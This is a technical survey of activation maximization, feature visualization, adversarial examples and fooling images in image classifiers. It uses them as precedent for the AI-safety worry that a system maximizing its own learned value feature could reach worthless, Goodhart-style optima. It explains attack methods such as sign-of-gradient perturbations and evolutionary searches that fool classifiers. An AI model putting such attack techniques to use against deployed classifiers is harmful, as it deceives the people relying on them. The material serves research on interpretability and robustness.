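# Activation maximization and feature visualization as precedent for optimizing learned concepts

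## How an input is optimized to excite a learned concept

Activation maximization is a method for finding out what a part of a trained neural network responds to. A researcher picks one element of the network, such as its score for the class "bell pepper", and searches for the input that maximizes its value. For image networks the result is a picture, and making such pictures to inspect a network is usually called feature visualization. *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network* (Erhan, Bengio and colleagues, 2009) introduced and named activation maximization.

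The idea has a precedent in neuroscience. In the 1950s Hubel and Wiesel showed a cat various images while recording from its visual cortex, and found a cell that fired for edges at a particular orientation. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2019) make this comparison in their survey, *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization*. Hubel and Wiesel had to try one stimulus after another, whereas someone studying an artificial network can calculate which change to the image would raise the response and then make that change.

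People also cite activation maximization as evidence in an argument about AI safety. Language models, which learn to predict the next word from large amounts of text, develop internal representations of things people value, such as honesty or moral goodness. If a capable system searched for whatever most excites its own representation of "good", it might find good outcomes, or it might find the equivalent of the noise patterns that activation maximization often produces in image networks when the search is unconstrained.

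### The network and the search

An image network receives a picture as a grid of numbers. CaffeNet, the classifier used for most of the illustrations in the survey by Nguyen and colleagues, takes pictures of 227 by 227 pixels with three colour values each, about 155,000 numbers in all, and sorts them into 1,000 categories. The network has layers of simple elements, called neurons, between its input and output. Each neuron computes a weighted sum of numbers from the layer before it, applies a fixed function to the sum and passes the result on. During training, an algorithm sets the weights by running labelled photographs through the network and repeatedly adjusting every weight slightly to reduce the network's errors.

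A "unit" here is anything in the network whose response can be summarized as one number. It can be a single neuron, a channel (a group of neurons that apply the same weights at different places in the image), or a direction (a fixed weighted combination of many neurons' responses). The final layer has one unit per class, and each unit's raw score is called a logit. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing each result by the sum of the results.

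Optimizing an input for a class's logit can give a different result from optimizing it for the class's probability. Suppose a network has two classes, with logits of 5 and 3. The first class has a probability of about 0.88. Raising its logit to 7 increases that probability to about 0.98, but so does lowering the other logit to 1. A search for high probability can therefore succeed by removing evidence for the other classes, without adding anything to the picture that resembles the target class. *Feature Visualization* (2017), an article in the online journal Distill, reports that optimizing logits produces better-looking images. It gives this as the standard explanation, but notes that softmax may also be harder to optimize through.

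The other thing the search needs is the gradient. For a given picture and a given unit, the gradient is a list with one entry per pixel value, and each entry gives the rate at which the unit's response would rise if that value rose slightly and all the others stayed put. The procedure is then short:

1. Freeze the network's weights at their trained values.
2. Start from an image of random noise. Erhan and colleagues drew each pixel independently and uniformly between 0 and 1.
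3. Run the image through the network, read off the unit's response and compute the gradient.
4. Move every pixel a small step along the gradient: x_{t+1} = x_t + ε · ∂a/∂x_t, where x_t is the image after t steps, a is the unit's response and ε is a step size that the researcher finds by trial.
5. Repeat until the response has more or less stopped rising, or for a set number of steps.

For a neuron in the first layer, one can work out the best input by hand. Before any activation function, the neuron's response to an image x is w·x + b, where w is its list of weights and b is a constant, so the gradient is w for every image. Each step adds a little more of w, and the response grows without limit as the pixel values grow. Erhan and colleagues therefore search only among images of a fixed overall size, or norm, ρ, and rescale the image to that size after every step. The best input is then ρw/‖w‖,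 a picture of the neuron's own weights. Deeper in the network no such formula exists, and gradient ascent can settle on a local peak, an image that no small change improves although a better one exists elsewhere. Erhan and colleagues dealt with this by running the search from nine random starts and keeping the best result.

Fixing the norm is one way to restrict the search. The more general form, which most later work uses in some version, is

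x* = argmax_x [a(x) − λR(x)]

Here x is a candidate input and a(x) is the unit's response to it, with the weights held constant. R(x) is the regularizer, which is large for inputs the researcher wants to avoid. One common choice, total variation, adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels, so it is larger for speckle than for smooth colour. The factor λ, zero or positive, sets how heavily R counts against a. "Argmax" means that x* is the input for which the bracketed expression is largest. Nguyen and colleagues write an equivalent formula without λ and set the balance with two separate step sizes, one for increasing a and one for reducing R.

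At λ = 0, only the unit's activation affects the result. When λ is very large, the image mostly reflects the preferences of whoever chose the regularizer R. Much of the research between 2015 and 2017 went into finding an R that made images recognizable, and any image from that period depends on both the network and the regularizer.

### Typical examples, top-scoring examples and optimized inputs

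Three different kinds of image could be taken to represent a network's concept of a bell pepper. A typical example is an ordinary photograph of a pepper, such as one drawn at random from all pictures of peppers. The top dataset example is the photograph in the dataset with the highest pepper logit. The optimized input is the image x* that the search constructs, which may not resemble any photograph ever taken.

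The optimized input scores at least as high as the top dataset example if the search works and its constraints allow ordinary photographs, because the search chooses from a larger set of inputs. The top dataset example in turn scores at least as high as a typical one, but the three may look different.

Dataset examples are real, but they can be hard to interpret. Nguyen and colleagues note that if a unit responds strongly to a photograph of a bird on a branch, the photograph doesn't show whether the bird or the branch is responsible. Optimization can help because a search that starts from noise should add a branch only if the branch raises the response. *Feature Visualization* argues for the method mainly on the grounds that it separates what causes a response from what merely accompanies the cause. The same article concedes that a dataset has examples at every level of response, whereas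 an optimizer generally returns a single extreme.

Erhan and colleagues could compare activation maximization with sampling directly, because one of their networks, a deep belief net, could generate images as well as score them. They fixed a unit in the "on" position and had the network produce samples. The samples, or their average, could resemble training examples, while the images from activation maximization looked more like parts of images. Erhan and colleagues thought the parts might be the more accurate account of what the unit does. That may well be right for someone inspecting a network, but it is less encouraging for someone who hoped the optimized image would be an especially good example of the whole.

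Bayes' rule shows where the gap comes from. Write y for "the concept is present". A sample is a draw from p(x|y), the distribution of inputs given the concept. A search for the highest probability of the concept maximizes p(y|x) instead, and

p(y|x) = p(x|y) · p(y) / p(x)

Since p(y) is the same for every input, maximizing p(y|x) means finding the input with the largest ratio of p(x|y) to p(x), however common or rare that input is. A picture that hardly ever occurs can score higher than every normal photograph if it would be even rarer without the concept. A classifier also only estimates p(y|x), and it saw almost no training examples from regions where p(x) is close to zero, so its estimates there are extrapolations. Erhan and colleagues show that sampling and maximizing agree when p(x|y) is concentrated tightly enough around one input, but add that it is easy to imagine this failing.

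A prior, a model of which inputs are likely to occur, supplies the missing factor p(x). If R(x) is −log p(x) and λ is 1, maximizing log p(y|x) − λR(x) yields the most probable input given the concept. This input is the peak of the distribution and may not look like a typical sample from it. Nguyen and colleagues describe a variant that draws approximate samples by adding random noise at every step of the search.

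### The Goodhart effect

The gap between scoring well and being a good example is an instance of the Goodhart effect. In AI, the term means that a measure loses its link to what it measures once someone optimizes it. The effect is named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to break down once someone uses them for control.

*Embedded Agency* (2019), a study of agents that are part of the world they reason about, adopts Manheim and Garrabrant's list of four mechanisms by which optimizing a measure can fail to achieve the goal. In the regressional kind, the measure correlates imperfectly with the goal, so selecting on it selects for error as well as quality. For example, a coach who drafts basketball players on height alone will get tall players who are not the best ones. In the causal kind, changing the measure doesn't change the goal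 because something else caused both. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives the example of answer length, which might correlate with quality because informative answers tend to be long; selecting for length then yields longer answers that are no better. The adversarial kind requires someone who deliberately games the measure.

Extremal Goodhart is the kind most relevant to activation maximization. As *Embedded Agency* describes it, the measure tracks the goal well for typical outputs, but optimizing too hard leads to atypical outputs, where the relation is different. A noise image with a high pepper logit closely fits this description, and producing it requires no adversary. Adversarial examples are closely related, though. *Learned Features*, a chapter of an online book on interpretable machine learning, points out that they also come from maximizing a unit. The search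 starts from a real photograph and maximizes the unit for a wrong class, so that a slightly altered school bus is classified as an ostrich.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove that the result of optimizing a flawed measure depends on the tail of the discrepancy between the measure and the goal, or roughly on how often very large errors occur. If such errors are rare enough, a very high score still mostly reflects the goal, but if they are common, the highest scores are mostly error. They call the effect weak when over-optimizing is useless for the goal and strong when it does harm. So knowing that a network's concept of a pepper, or of goodness, contains errors tells us very little about what optimizing it will produce. We would also need to know how large the errors get on the inputs a search can reach, which people can investigate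 in image networks by running the search and looking at the images it produces.

### Value features

The corresponding unit in a language model is a value feature, which tracks something people value. Cho, Li and Leshinskaya (2026), in *Value Entanglement*, built one for morality from 48 sentences describing good actions and 48 describing bad ones. They averaged the network's internal activity over each set and subtracted one average from the other to get a direction v. The score of a new sentence x is then a(x) = v·h(x), where h(x) is the network's internal activity on that sentence. Using this a(x) in the objective above gives activation maximization for moral goodness, although the small steps used for pixels need some replacement because text comes in discrete words. *Internal Value Alignment in Large Language Models through Controlled Value Vector Activation* (2025) instead fits a linear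 classifier to separate texts that express a value from texts that do not, and takes the direction perpendicular to the boundary.

Such features do track real properties of ordinary text, but they can also mix concepts together. The scores from Cho and colleagues' morality direction correlated with human ratings of 464 moral scenarios, and showed no significant correlation with unrelated attributes such as the sizes of animals. But when Cho and colleagues asked the model Qwen2.5 7B to rate grammar from −10 to 10, it gave −3.77 to a well-formed sentence about abandoning one's children at a rest stop and 9.29 to one about spending retirement savings on clean water. Inside the same model, scores for morality and grammaticality had a correlation of up to 0.75 on sentences that Cho and colleagues had written to separate the two. The influence ran mostly from morality to grammar, so the morality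 scores were little affected.

A model may also not have a single representation of a given value. In *Steering Geometry*, Abootorabi, Saghafian and colleagues (2026) extracted directions for 20 human values and compared them with a psychological theory that arranges values in a circle, with compatible values adjacent and conflicting ones opposite. In one base model, directions built from average differences in activity matched the circle moderately well, with a rank correlation of up to 0.51. Directions fitted to produce a desired behaviour reached at most 0.12, although adding them to the model's activity steered its output about as effectively. Two directions for the same value can therefore have similar effects on normal prompts but relate differently to the directions for other values, and the inputs that most excite them could also differ.

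All these checks used sentences that people might write. This is like testing the pepper unit on photographs of vegetables, a test that an image network passes even though it gives its highest scores to noise.

### What corresponds to what

| Vision experiments | A system that maximizes its representation of "good" |
|---|---|
| An image, as a grid of pixel values | A plan, or a text |
| The logit of a class | A value feature |
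| Gradient ascent on the pixels | Planning, or another search through candidates |
| The regularizer R | Whatever limits the search, such as a penalty on unusual plans |
| A recognizable pepper | An outcome people would judge good |
| A noise pattern with a high logit | A high-scoring outcome people would judge worthless or bad |

*Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019) supports the comparison in the third row, since it counts planning algorithms as optimizers because they search through possible plans for ones that do well by some objective. The comparisons in the last two rows are weaker. Judging a plan requires predicting its consequences, which both the system and the people checking it may get wrong, whereas anybody can see that a noise pattern is not a pepper.

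The comparison also applies only if the system maximizes. A classifier used to sort holiday photographs, for example, would not normally be given the image that maximizes its logit. In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, Carlsmith accepts that extreme optimization for slightly wrong long-term goals would lead to a world of roughly no value by human standards, but he denies that anyone needs to build AI with such goals. He notes that image models classify in ways no human would and are still reliable enough for practical use.

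The vision experiments change the input and keep the network's weights fixed. *Human-aligned Deep Learning* (2025) describes training as the reverse, with the images fixed and the weights changing. The vision results therefore apply most directly to a trained system that uses a fixed value feature to choose among plans. Training a language model to score highly on one of its own value features is different, because the update can change the weights that compute the feature as well as those that produce the text. The score may then rise because the text improved or because the feature now responds to something else. The second cannot happen when the weights are frozen. Training against a separate, frozen scorer is closer to activation maximization, because the scorer stays fixed while the optimizer changes the text, though the optimizer can reach only texts that the model being trained can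 learn to write.

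## 2009–2015: the first optimized images and the fooling images

The first optimized images came from small networks trained on small pictures, and many of them looked reasonable. Erhan and colleagues trained deep belief nets and stacked denoising autoencoders without labels. The autoencoders learn by reconstructing pictures from noisy copies. The training data were either 2.5 million handwritten digits of 28 by 28 pixels (distorted versions of the MNIST dataset) or 100,000 12-by-12-pixel patches of natural photographs. When optimizing an image, Erhan and colleagues held its norm at the average norm of the training examples, but they let individual pixels leave the normal range of 0 to 1 because keeping them inside it gave worse pictures.

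Some third-layer units in the digit networks yielded what Erhan and colleagues called pseudo-digits, while units in the photograph networks yielded gratings and corners. Most of the nine random starts led to roughly the same picture. This surprised them, since nothing guarantees that a deep unit's activation has one main peak. The agreement disappeared when they used patches of 20 by 20 pixels. They suspected that the method had worked only because digits and tiny patches are simple, and doubted that it would work on larger images.

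In *Building High-level Features Using Large Scale Unsupervised Learning* (2011), Le, Ranzato and colleagues trained a network with a billion connections on 10 million unlabeled 200-by-200-pixel frames from YouTube videos, then looked for units that happened to separate faces from other things. The best unit correctly classified 81.7% of 37,000 test images. Answering "no face" every time would have scored 64.8%, and the best of 100,000 simple linear filters scored 74%. Other units reached 74.8% for cat faces and 76.7% for human bodies. When Le and colleagues searched for the image of norm 1 that most activated the face unit, they got a blurred but recognizable face. The same search on the cat unit produced a cat.

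These detectors were weak, yet their optimized images resemble their concepts more closely than those later produced from far more accurate classifiers. Accuracy on test images is therefore a poor guide to what an optimized image will look like. One possible reason is that both teams trained their networks to model or reconstruct whole pictures, whereas a classifier needs only the features that separate one class from another. But Erhan and colleagues saw similar results after further training with labels, so this can't be the whole explanation, at least for small images.

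### Class pictures from an ImageNet classifier

Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, applied the method to a classifier of full-sized photographs. Their network had learned from 1.2 million labelled pictures in the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, and the right class was among its top five guesses for about 82% of new photographs. They searched for

I* = argmax_I [S_c(I) − λ‖I‖²]

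where S_c(I) is the logit of class c for image I. The regularizer is the squared norm, usually called an L2 penalty. They subtracted the average training image from every input, started the search from zero, and added the average back at the end. The penalty therefore pulled each pixel towards its average value and kept the contrast down. It did nothing specifically against noise, because a photograph and a field of static with the same norm incur the same penalty.

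They maximized the logit to keep the search from merely lowering other classes' scores, and got less clear pictures when they tried the probability.

The pictures did not look like photographs, but they contained recognizable pieces of their classes. *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2014) later described them as showing dog faces, fox ears and cup handles, with features such as the ears repeated across the image. If an ear raises the fox logit wherever it occurs, more ears raise it further, and a weak penalty on contrast does little to prevent the repetition. Simonyan and colleagues noted that a single picture captured several aspects of a class's appearance.

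### Adversarial inputs

In the same month, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, reported two findings that made such pictures harder to interpret. For the first, they collected the real test images that most strongly activated a given unit and found that these shared a visible property, such as a round stroke in the same place. Images chosen in the same way for random directions also had something in common, so single units seemed no more meaningful than random directions. Szegedy and colleagues added that this kind of inspection helps explain how a network behaves on images like those in the dataset, but not how it behaves on others.

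Their second finding was that the network could misclassify images very close to those in the dataset. Given a photograph x and a wrong label l, they looked for the smallest change r that would make the network label x + r as l, while keeping all pixels in range. This is hard to solve exactly, so they minimized c|r| + loss(x + r, l), where the loss falls as the network becomes more confident in l, and searched for a suitable constant c. In effect, they maximized the network's confidence in a wrong label, with closeness to a real photograph as the regularizer.

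The search succeeded on every image they tried. The ImageNet classifier AlexNet labelled altered photographs of various subjects as ostriches. The average change was about 0.0065 on a scale from 0 to 1, less than two of the 256 brightness levels in an ordinary digital image. On MNIST, changes of about 0.065 made a network with a 1.5% error rate misclassify every digit, whereas random noise about fifteen times as large left 51% of digits correctly classified.

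Adversarial inputs also transferred between networks to some extent. Szegedy and colleagues trained two networks on separate halves of MNIST, made adversarial inputs for one and enlarged the changes to 0.1. The other network misclassified 43% of these inputs, compared with 2.7% for random noise of the same size. At the original, smaller size, it misclassified only 5.9%. The two networks made some of the same mistakes despite sharing no training images, which is hard to explain as an accident of a single training run. Szegedy and colleagues guessed that adversarial inputs are rare but densely scattered through the space of images, much as rational numbers are among the real numbers.

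Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, proposed a simpler account. For a linear score w·x, changing the input by η changes the score by w·η. If each pixel value can change by at most ε, the score rises most when η = ε·sign(w), which moves every pixel value up or down by ε according to the sign of its weight. With n pixel values and weights of average magnitude m, the score rises by εmn.

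Suppose an image has 150,000 pixel values between 0 and 1, every weight has size 0.01, and we change each value by 0.004, or about one brightness level, in the direction that raises the score. The score rises by 0.004 × 0.01 × 150,000 = 6. If one class has a logit of 3 and its only rival has 5, adding 6 to the first raises its probability from 0.12 to 0.98. If we choose the sign of each change at random instead, the effects mostly cancel and the score typically moves by about 0.015, so random noise is a poor test for adversarial inputs. The effect also depends on the number of pixels. On a digit with 784 pixels, the same coordinated change would raise the score by only 0.03.

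The calculation is exact for a linear classifier. Goodfellow and colleagues trained one to tell 3s from 7s, with an error rate of 1.6%. Changing each pixel by 0.25 according to the sign of its weight raised the error rate to 99%. The added pattern looks unrelated to 3s or 7s to a person, so an alien optimum does not require a deep or complicated network. For deep networks, they replaced w with the gradient at the given image. A single step of this kind, with ε = 0.007, changed GoogLeNet's label for a photograph of a panda to "gibbon".

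They also found that adversarial inputs occupy broad, continuous regions, which is evidence against the idea that they lie in scattered pockets. The linear explanation is in more doubt. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested its assumption that a network is approximately linear between a normal input and its adversarial version, and found more non-linearity in the adversarial direction than in random ones. This undermines the derivation as an exact account of deep networks, but the attack based on it works, and many small effects can add up without being perfectly linear. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) say that researchers still have no consensus on the mechanism. They propose superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons by letting the features overlap.

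### The fooling images

An adversarial input still looks like a photograph. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, who later wrote the survey of feature visualization, dropped the requirement to stay close to a photograph and looked for any image a network would confidently assign to a class. They had hoped the images would be recognizable.

They tested a version of AlexNet and a small MNIST network called LeNet, which had an error rate of 0.94%. Their main method was an evolutionary search, which needs no gradient. The search keeps the best image found so far for each class. It repeatedly picks one of these images, alters a copy at random and runs the copy through the network. The copy then replaces the stored image for any class in which it gets a higher probability. Simonyan and colleagues had used the logit instead, because maximizing the probability gave less clear pictures.

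Nguyen and colleagues ran the search with two ways of encoding an image:

- In the direct encoding, every pixel has its own numbers, which start as random noise and change independently.
- In the indirect encoding, a small network called a CPPN (compositional pattern-producing network) takes the coordinates of a pixel and returns its colour. The search alters this small network, so one change can affect the whole picture, and the results tend to have symmetry and repetition.

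The second encoding could produce recognizable images. Visitors to the website Picbreeder had used it to breed pictures of objects by choosing the ones they liked, and AlexNet often gave those pictures labels related to the ones the visitors had given them.

On MNIST, both encodings produced images that LeNet classified as particular digits with 99.99% confidence but that people could not recognize as digits. The direct encoding needed fewer than 50 generations. The directly encoded images looked like static, while the CPPN images had strokes and bars, and many of those classified as 1s had a vertical bar.

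ImageNet was harder for the direct encoding. After 20,000 generations, the median confidence across the 1,000 classes was only 21.59%, though 45 classes had an image at 99% or more. The CPPN encoding reached a median of 88.11% after 5,000 generations, compared with 86.7% for real photographs that the network classified correctly. Nguyen and colleagues also used gradient ascent on the probability, starting from the average ImageNet picture plus a little noise, and reached 99.99% confidence with mostly unrecognizable images.

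The low figure for the direct encoding was due to a short search. In *SPOOF*, Gupta, Adami and Dolson (2025) repeated the experiments and got similar numbers with the original settings. They then allowed about 50,000 trial images per class instead of the original 2,000 to 8,000. They also tested two newer networks, the convolutional ResNet-50 and the transformer ViT-B/16, and added a much simpler search. It starts from a black image, changes one random pixel value at a time and keeps any change that raises the confidence. The table gives the median confidence across ImageNet's 1,000 classes.

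| Search | AlexNet, 2014 | AlexNet, repeated in 2025 | AlexNet, longer search | ResNet-50, longer search | ViT-B/16, longer search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct encoding | 21.59% | 25.89% | 99.91% | 79.51% | 99.49% |
| CPPN encoding | 88.11% | 90.81% | 99.15% | 81.82% | 92.41% |
| One pixel value at a time | – | – | 96.85% | 98.02% | 99.61% |

The simple search altered fewer than 4% of the pixels, so its images are almost entirely black. Newer architectures still have the problem, and the transformer was the easiest of the three to fool under most settings.

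Some fooling images worked on more than one network. Nguyen and colleagues trained the same ImageNet architecture twice from different random starting weights, and 64% of the images evolved on one network got the same top label from the other. Only 6% got at least 99% confidence from both. Between AlexNet and GoogLeNet, two different architectures, agreement on the top label fell to around 20%. When the search used the average score of three networks, it still found fooling images with at least 90% average confidence for 231 classes.

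Nguyen and colleagues' leading explanation for fooling images was that a classifier learns only to divide up the space of images, and that the region it assigns to a class can be far larger than the part that real examples occupy. They suggested that a model that also estimated p(x) might be harder to fool, because it could discount improbable inputs. Goodfellow and colleagues tested one such model, a generative network that classified MNIST digits with 0.88% error, and small adversarial changes raised its error to 97.5%. That experiment used altered digits rather than fooling images, but it shows that learning to model the inputs does not guarantee robustness.

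Goodfellow and colleagues also argued that the evolutionary search was unnecessary, at least on small images. They fed random noise to an MNIST classifier, and it assigned more than 98% of the noise images to some digit with a probability above one half. Their noise included values outside the normal pixel range, which made this an easier test than the one Nguyen and colleagues used. To target a specific class on CIFAR-10, a dataset of 32-by-32 photographs in ten classes, they added one gradient step to the noise, which worked on about 75% of attempts. A different type of network, whose units respond only near a stored example, assigned none of the noise to a digit, but such networks generalize poorly to new images.

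More recent measurements support the idea of oversized regions. In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) started from random static and used gradient ascent to raise a class's probability above 90%. They estimated that, for a standard CIFAR-10 network, the resulting images varied in about 3,060 of 3,072 dimensions, while real photographs of a class varied in about 10 by the same measure. The starting images contribute to the first figure, since static varies in every dimension. Even so, it means that the search can start almost anywhere and find a confident "cat" while the images keep the variety they started with. If most of a class's region looks like static, a search with nothing to guide it towards photographs has little chance of ending at one.

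### Retraining against the fooling images

Nguyen and colleagues tested whether training a network on labeled fooling images would protect it against them. They added an extra class for fooling images, trained a new network on the enlarged dataset, and ran the CPPN search against that network.

On MNIST they trained 15 networks in this way, adding the latest fooling images to the training set each time. By the end, the extra class made up about a quarter of the training set. The network's error on real digits stayed around 1%, and the search could still fool it with a median confidence of 99.15%. The median fell to between 70% and 80% in a few rounds but always rose again.

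Retraining worked better on ImageNet, where a single round with 9,000 fooling images lowered the median confidence that the search could reach from 88.1% to 11.7%. However, the retrained network put 45 of 70 recognizable Picbreeder pictures into the fooling class, although none of its training images came from that website. It had apparently learned to detect the style of CPPN pictures, which is much easier than learning what does and doesn't belong to each of 1,000 classes. Nguyen and colleagues suspected that retraining helped less with digits because CPPN images differ less from digits than from photographs.

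Gupta and colleagues got weaker protection when they repeated this. Retraining AlexNet reduced the median confidence of the CPPN images only from 90.81% to 83.97%. They retrained just the final layer, while Nguyen and colleagues trained a whole new network, which may account for much of the difference. The defence did work in one case, reducing the median confidence of ResNet-50 on the directly encoded images from 79.51% to 2.60%. But when they retrained ResNet-50 on images from the search that changes one pixel value at a time, that search still reached 99.72% with three times as many attempts.

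### How alien were the images?

Goodfellow and colleagues concluded that classifiers with high accuracy on new photographs had not learned what their classes were. They compared such classifiers to a "Potemkin village", which works on natural data but is exposed as a façade by improbable inputs. Before these results, it was natural to assume that high accuracy meant a classifier had learned roughly what its classes were. Researchers could also take a recognizable optimized image as confirmation that a unit had learned a concept, as Le and colleagues did with their face unit.

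Nguyen and colleagues pointed out that many CPPN images contain real features of their class. The "baseball" has red stitching on a white background, the "starfish" has the orange of a starfish and the blue of water, and the "remote control" has a grid of buttons. When they removed some of the repeated elements, the network's confidence often fell a little, so the repetition was contributing to the score. The network had learned features that distinguish baseballs from other classes, but not that a baseball has to be a single round object. A few images, including a chain-link fence and a computer keyboard, do resemble their class.

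Zhou and Firestone (2018), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, tested how far people share the networks' judgements. They showed people 48 of the CPPN images with two labels each, AlexNet's and a random one from the set, and asked which label the machine had chosen. People picked AlexNet's label 74% of the time, and also did better than chance on eight images that look like television static. Zhou and Firestone suggest that a classifier cannot distinguish an image that looks like a bagel from one that looks like it *is* a bagel, because it must choose a label from its list.

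Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, reanalysed these data and found that people agreed with the network much less than the headline figures suggest. When people chose among all 48 labels, they matched AlexNet on about 10% of images, against 2% by chance, and on 21 of the 48 images they agreed with it no more than chance would predict. Dujmović and colleagues then ran their own test with ten of the images. They offered four labels for each image and chose wrong labels that shared some visible feature with it. For an orange curve that AlexNet classified as a volcano, the alternatives were a lighter, a missile and a table lamp. Agreement was 28.5%, where guessing would give 25%. So people can often see a fooling image's broad features, but those features rarely single out one class for them as they do for the network.

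The search method also explains some of the strangeness. Goodfellow and colleagues observed that the geometric patterns in the CPPN images come from the encoding, not from a special vulnerability of networks to that kind of picture. The most unnatural results came from maximizing probability with no regularizer, or from encodings that made photographs hard to produce. When Nguyen and colleagues added an L2 penalty to their gradient ascent, the images became more recognizable and the average confidence was still 98.6%. Smaller steps with stronger blurring made some images clearer, but many classes then never reached 99% confidence. *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization* (2015) combined several new regularizers because earlier versions of the method had produced less recognizable images.

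## 2015–2017: hand-built constraints that made images recognizable

Taking logarithms in Bayes' rule turns the gap between typical and top-scoring images into a missing term:

log p(x|y) = log p(y|x) + log p(x) − log p(y)

Finding a likely image x for a class y means maximizing log p(y|x) + log p(x), but a classifier supplies only the first term. Between 2015 and 2017, researchers made optimized images recognizable by adding simple hand-written rules as rough substitutes for log p(x). One such rule penalized abrupt changes of colour.

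A two-feature example shows what the missing term does. Suppose examples of one class are scattered around the point (1, 0.1) and examples of another, equally common class around (−1, −0.1). In both classes the features are independent and normally distributed, with variances of 1 and 0.01, or standard deviations of 1 and 0.1. The class means are two standard deviations apart on each feature, so the features are equally informative. The ideal classifier weights each feature by the difference between the means divided by the variance, which gives weights of 2 and 20. Its score for the first class is 2x₁ + 20x₂, so the mean of that class scores 4, which corresponds to a probability of 98%.

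The table compares that mean with the results of three searches for a high score.

| Search | Result | Score | Standard deviations from the class mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (the class mean) | (1, 0.1) | 4 | 0 and 0 |
| One step of length 1 up the gradient, from the mean | (1.10, 1.10) | 24.1 | 0.1 and 10 |
| Score minus 10 times the squared length of x | (0.1, 1) | 20.2 | −0.9 and 9 |
| Score minus half the squared distance from the mean, in standard deviations | (3, 0.3) | 12 | 2 and 2 |

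The gradient step multiplies the score by six. It barely changes feature one but moves feature two to a value that almost no example of either class has. The L2 penalty in the third row, the kind Simonyan and colleagues used, limits the size of the result but not its direction. At any penalty strength, feature two is ten times as large as feature one, whereas in a typical example it is a tenth as large.

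In the last row, moving feature two by 0.1 is penalized as much as moving feature one by 1. The result is a caricature, with the proportions of a real example but both features exaggerated. Only about one in 2,000 members of the class is at least as extreme on both features.

The exaggeration comes from maximizing the logit. If the search used log p(y|x) and the true p(x), the best point would be the class mean. The probability there is already 98%, so its logarithm can rise by only 0.018, while the logit can rise at the same rate without limit. A real regularizer also usually contains no information about where the class mean is. If we centre the same penalty on the midpoint between the classes, the search ends at (2, 0.2), which is still one standard deviation too far on each feature.

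*Plug & Play Generative Networks* (Nguyen, Clune and colleagues, 2016) describes the earlier methods by how they treat log p(x), the log-probability of an image. The searches that produced fooling images gave this term a weight of zero. Shrinking the pixel values at each step, as an L2 penalty does, in effect assumes that images follow a normal distribution around the average image. Nguyen and colleagues also found that giving log p(x) and the class term separate weights worked better in practice than weighting them equally, as the probability identity requires.

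### Where the high-frequency patterns come from

In photographs, fine detail corresponds to feature two. Any picture is a sum of waves, from low frequencies that change gradually across the whole frame to high frequencies that alternate from one pixel to the next. Natural photographs have much more energy at low frequencies, so high frequencies vary little and even a small change in them is unusual.

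Yosinski, Clune and colleagues suggest in *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization* that this leads to large weights on fine detail. The first layer of an image network contains filters that respond to edges of various frequencies. Across four separately trained networks, the five filters tuned to the lowest frequencies had an average activation of 90, and the five tuned to the highest had 5.4. A second-layer unit that uses both generally needs larger weights on the high-frequency filters, because their activations are weaker. The gradient passes back through the same weights, so it is largest for changes in fine detail. They offer this as a tentative hypothesis. The mechanism is the same as in the two-feature example, where the feature that varied ten times less had a weight ten times larger.

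A second source is the way networks shrink pictures. A convolutional layer computes each response from a small window of pixels, then moves the window by a fixed distance called the stride. Odena, Dumoulin and Olah (2016) explain in *Deconvolution and Checkerboard Artifacts* that a pixel's gradient is the sum of the contributions from all the windows that contain it, and some pixels lie in more windows than others. If the window is three pixels wide and the stride is two, every second pixel lies in two windows and the rest lie in one. In two dimensions, some pixels lie in four windows and others in only one. Some pixels can therefore get several times the gradient of their neighbours for reasons unrelated to the picture, and repeated steps along this gradient produce a checkerboard pattern in the image.

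AlexNet's first layer has windows 11 pixels wide and a stride of 4, so each pixel lies in two or three windows along each axis and in four to nine windows in total.

Odena and colleagues also noticed less regular high-frequency patterns, which they attributed to max pooling. Max pooling keeps only the largest of a group of neighbouring responses, so the gradient reaches only the pixels that contributed to that response.

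One of their experiments supports the stride explanation. They trained image generators against a second network that judged the pictures. When that network's first layer had a stride of two, the generated pictures could show a strong pattern that repeated every two pixels. With an ordinary convolution there, the pattern was very mild.

Some of the noise in unconstrained images is therefore a by-product of computing gradients through a particular architecture, not evidence about the concept the network learned. This can't explain all of the noise, because searches by Nguyen and colleagues and by Gupta and colleagues that used no gradients also found static-like images that were classified with very high confidence, and Goodfellow and colleagues fooled a linear classifier that had neither strides nor pooling. *Feature Visualization*, by Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, lists strides and pooling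 as an important part of the cause but says that nobody fully understands the patterns. If the search runs long enough, some of what the unit detects also tends to appear beneath the noise.

### Penalties on roughness

Total variation, the sum of differences between neighbouring pixels, entered this research through a related problem. Mahendran and Vedaldi (2014), in *Understanding Deep Image Representations by Inverting Them*, recorded the activations that a photograph produced in one layer of a network. They then searched, starting from noise, for an image that would reproduce those activations. Their penalty on an image x was

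R(x) = Σ_{i,j} [(x_{i,j+1} − x_{i,j})² + (x_{i+1,j} − x_{i,j})²]^{β/2}

where x_{i,j} is the value of the pixel in row i and column j.

The exponent β affects how sharp edges are. If brightness rises from 0 to 1 along a row of pixels, β = 1 adds 1 to the penalty whether the rise happens in a single jump or in ten steps of 0.1. With β = 2, the jump still adds 1, but the ten steps add only 10 × 0.01 = 0.1, so minimizing the penalty favors gradual changes. Mahendran and Vedaldi found that β = 1 kept edges sharp but left isolated spikes in the picture. Setting β to 2 removed the spikes but made the picture look washed out.

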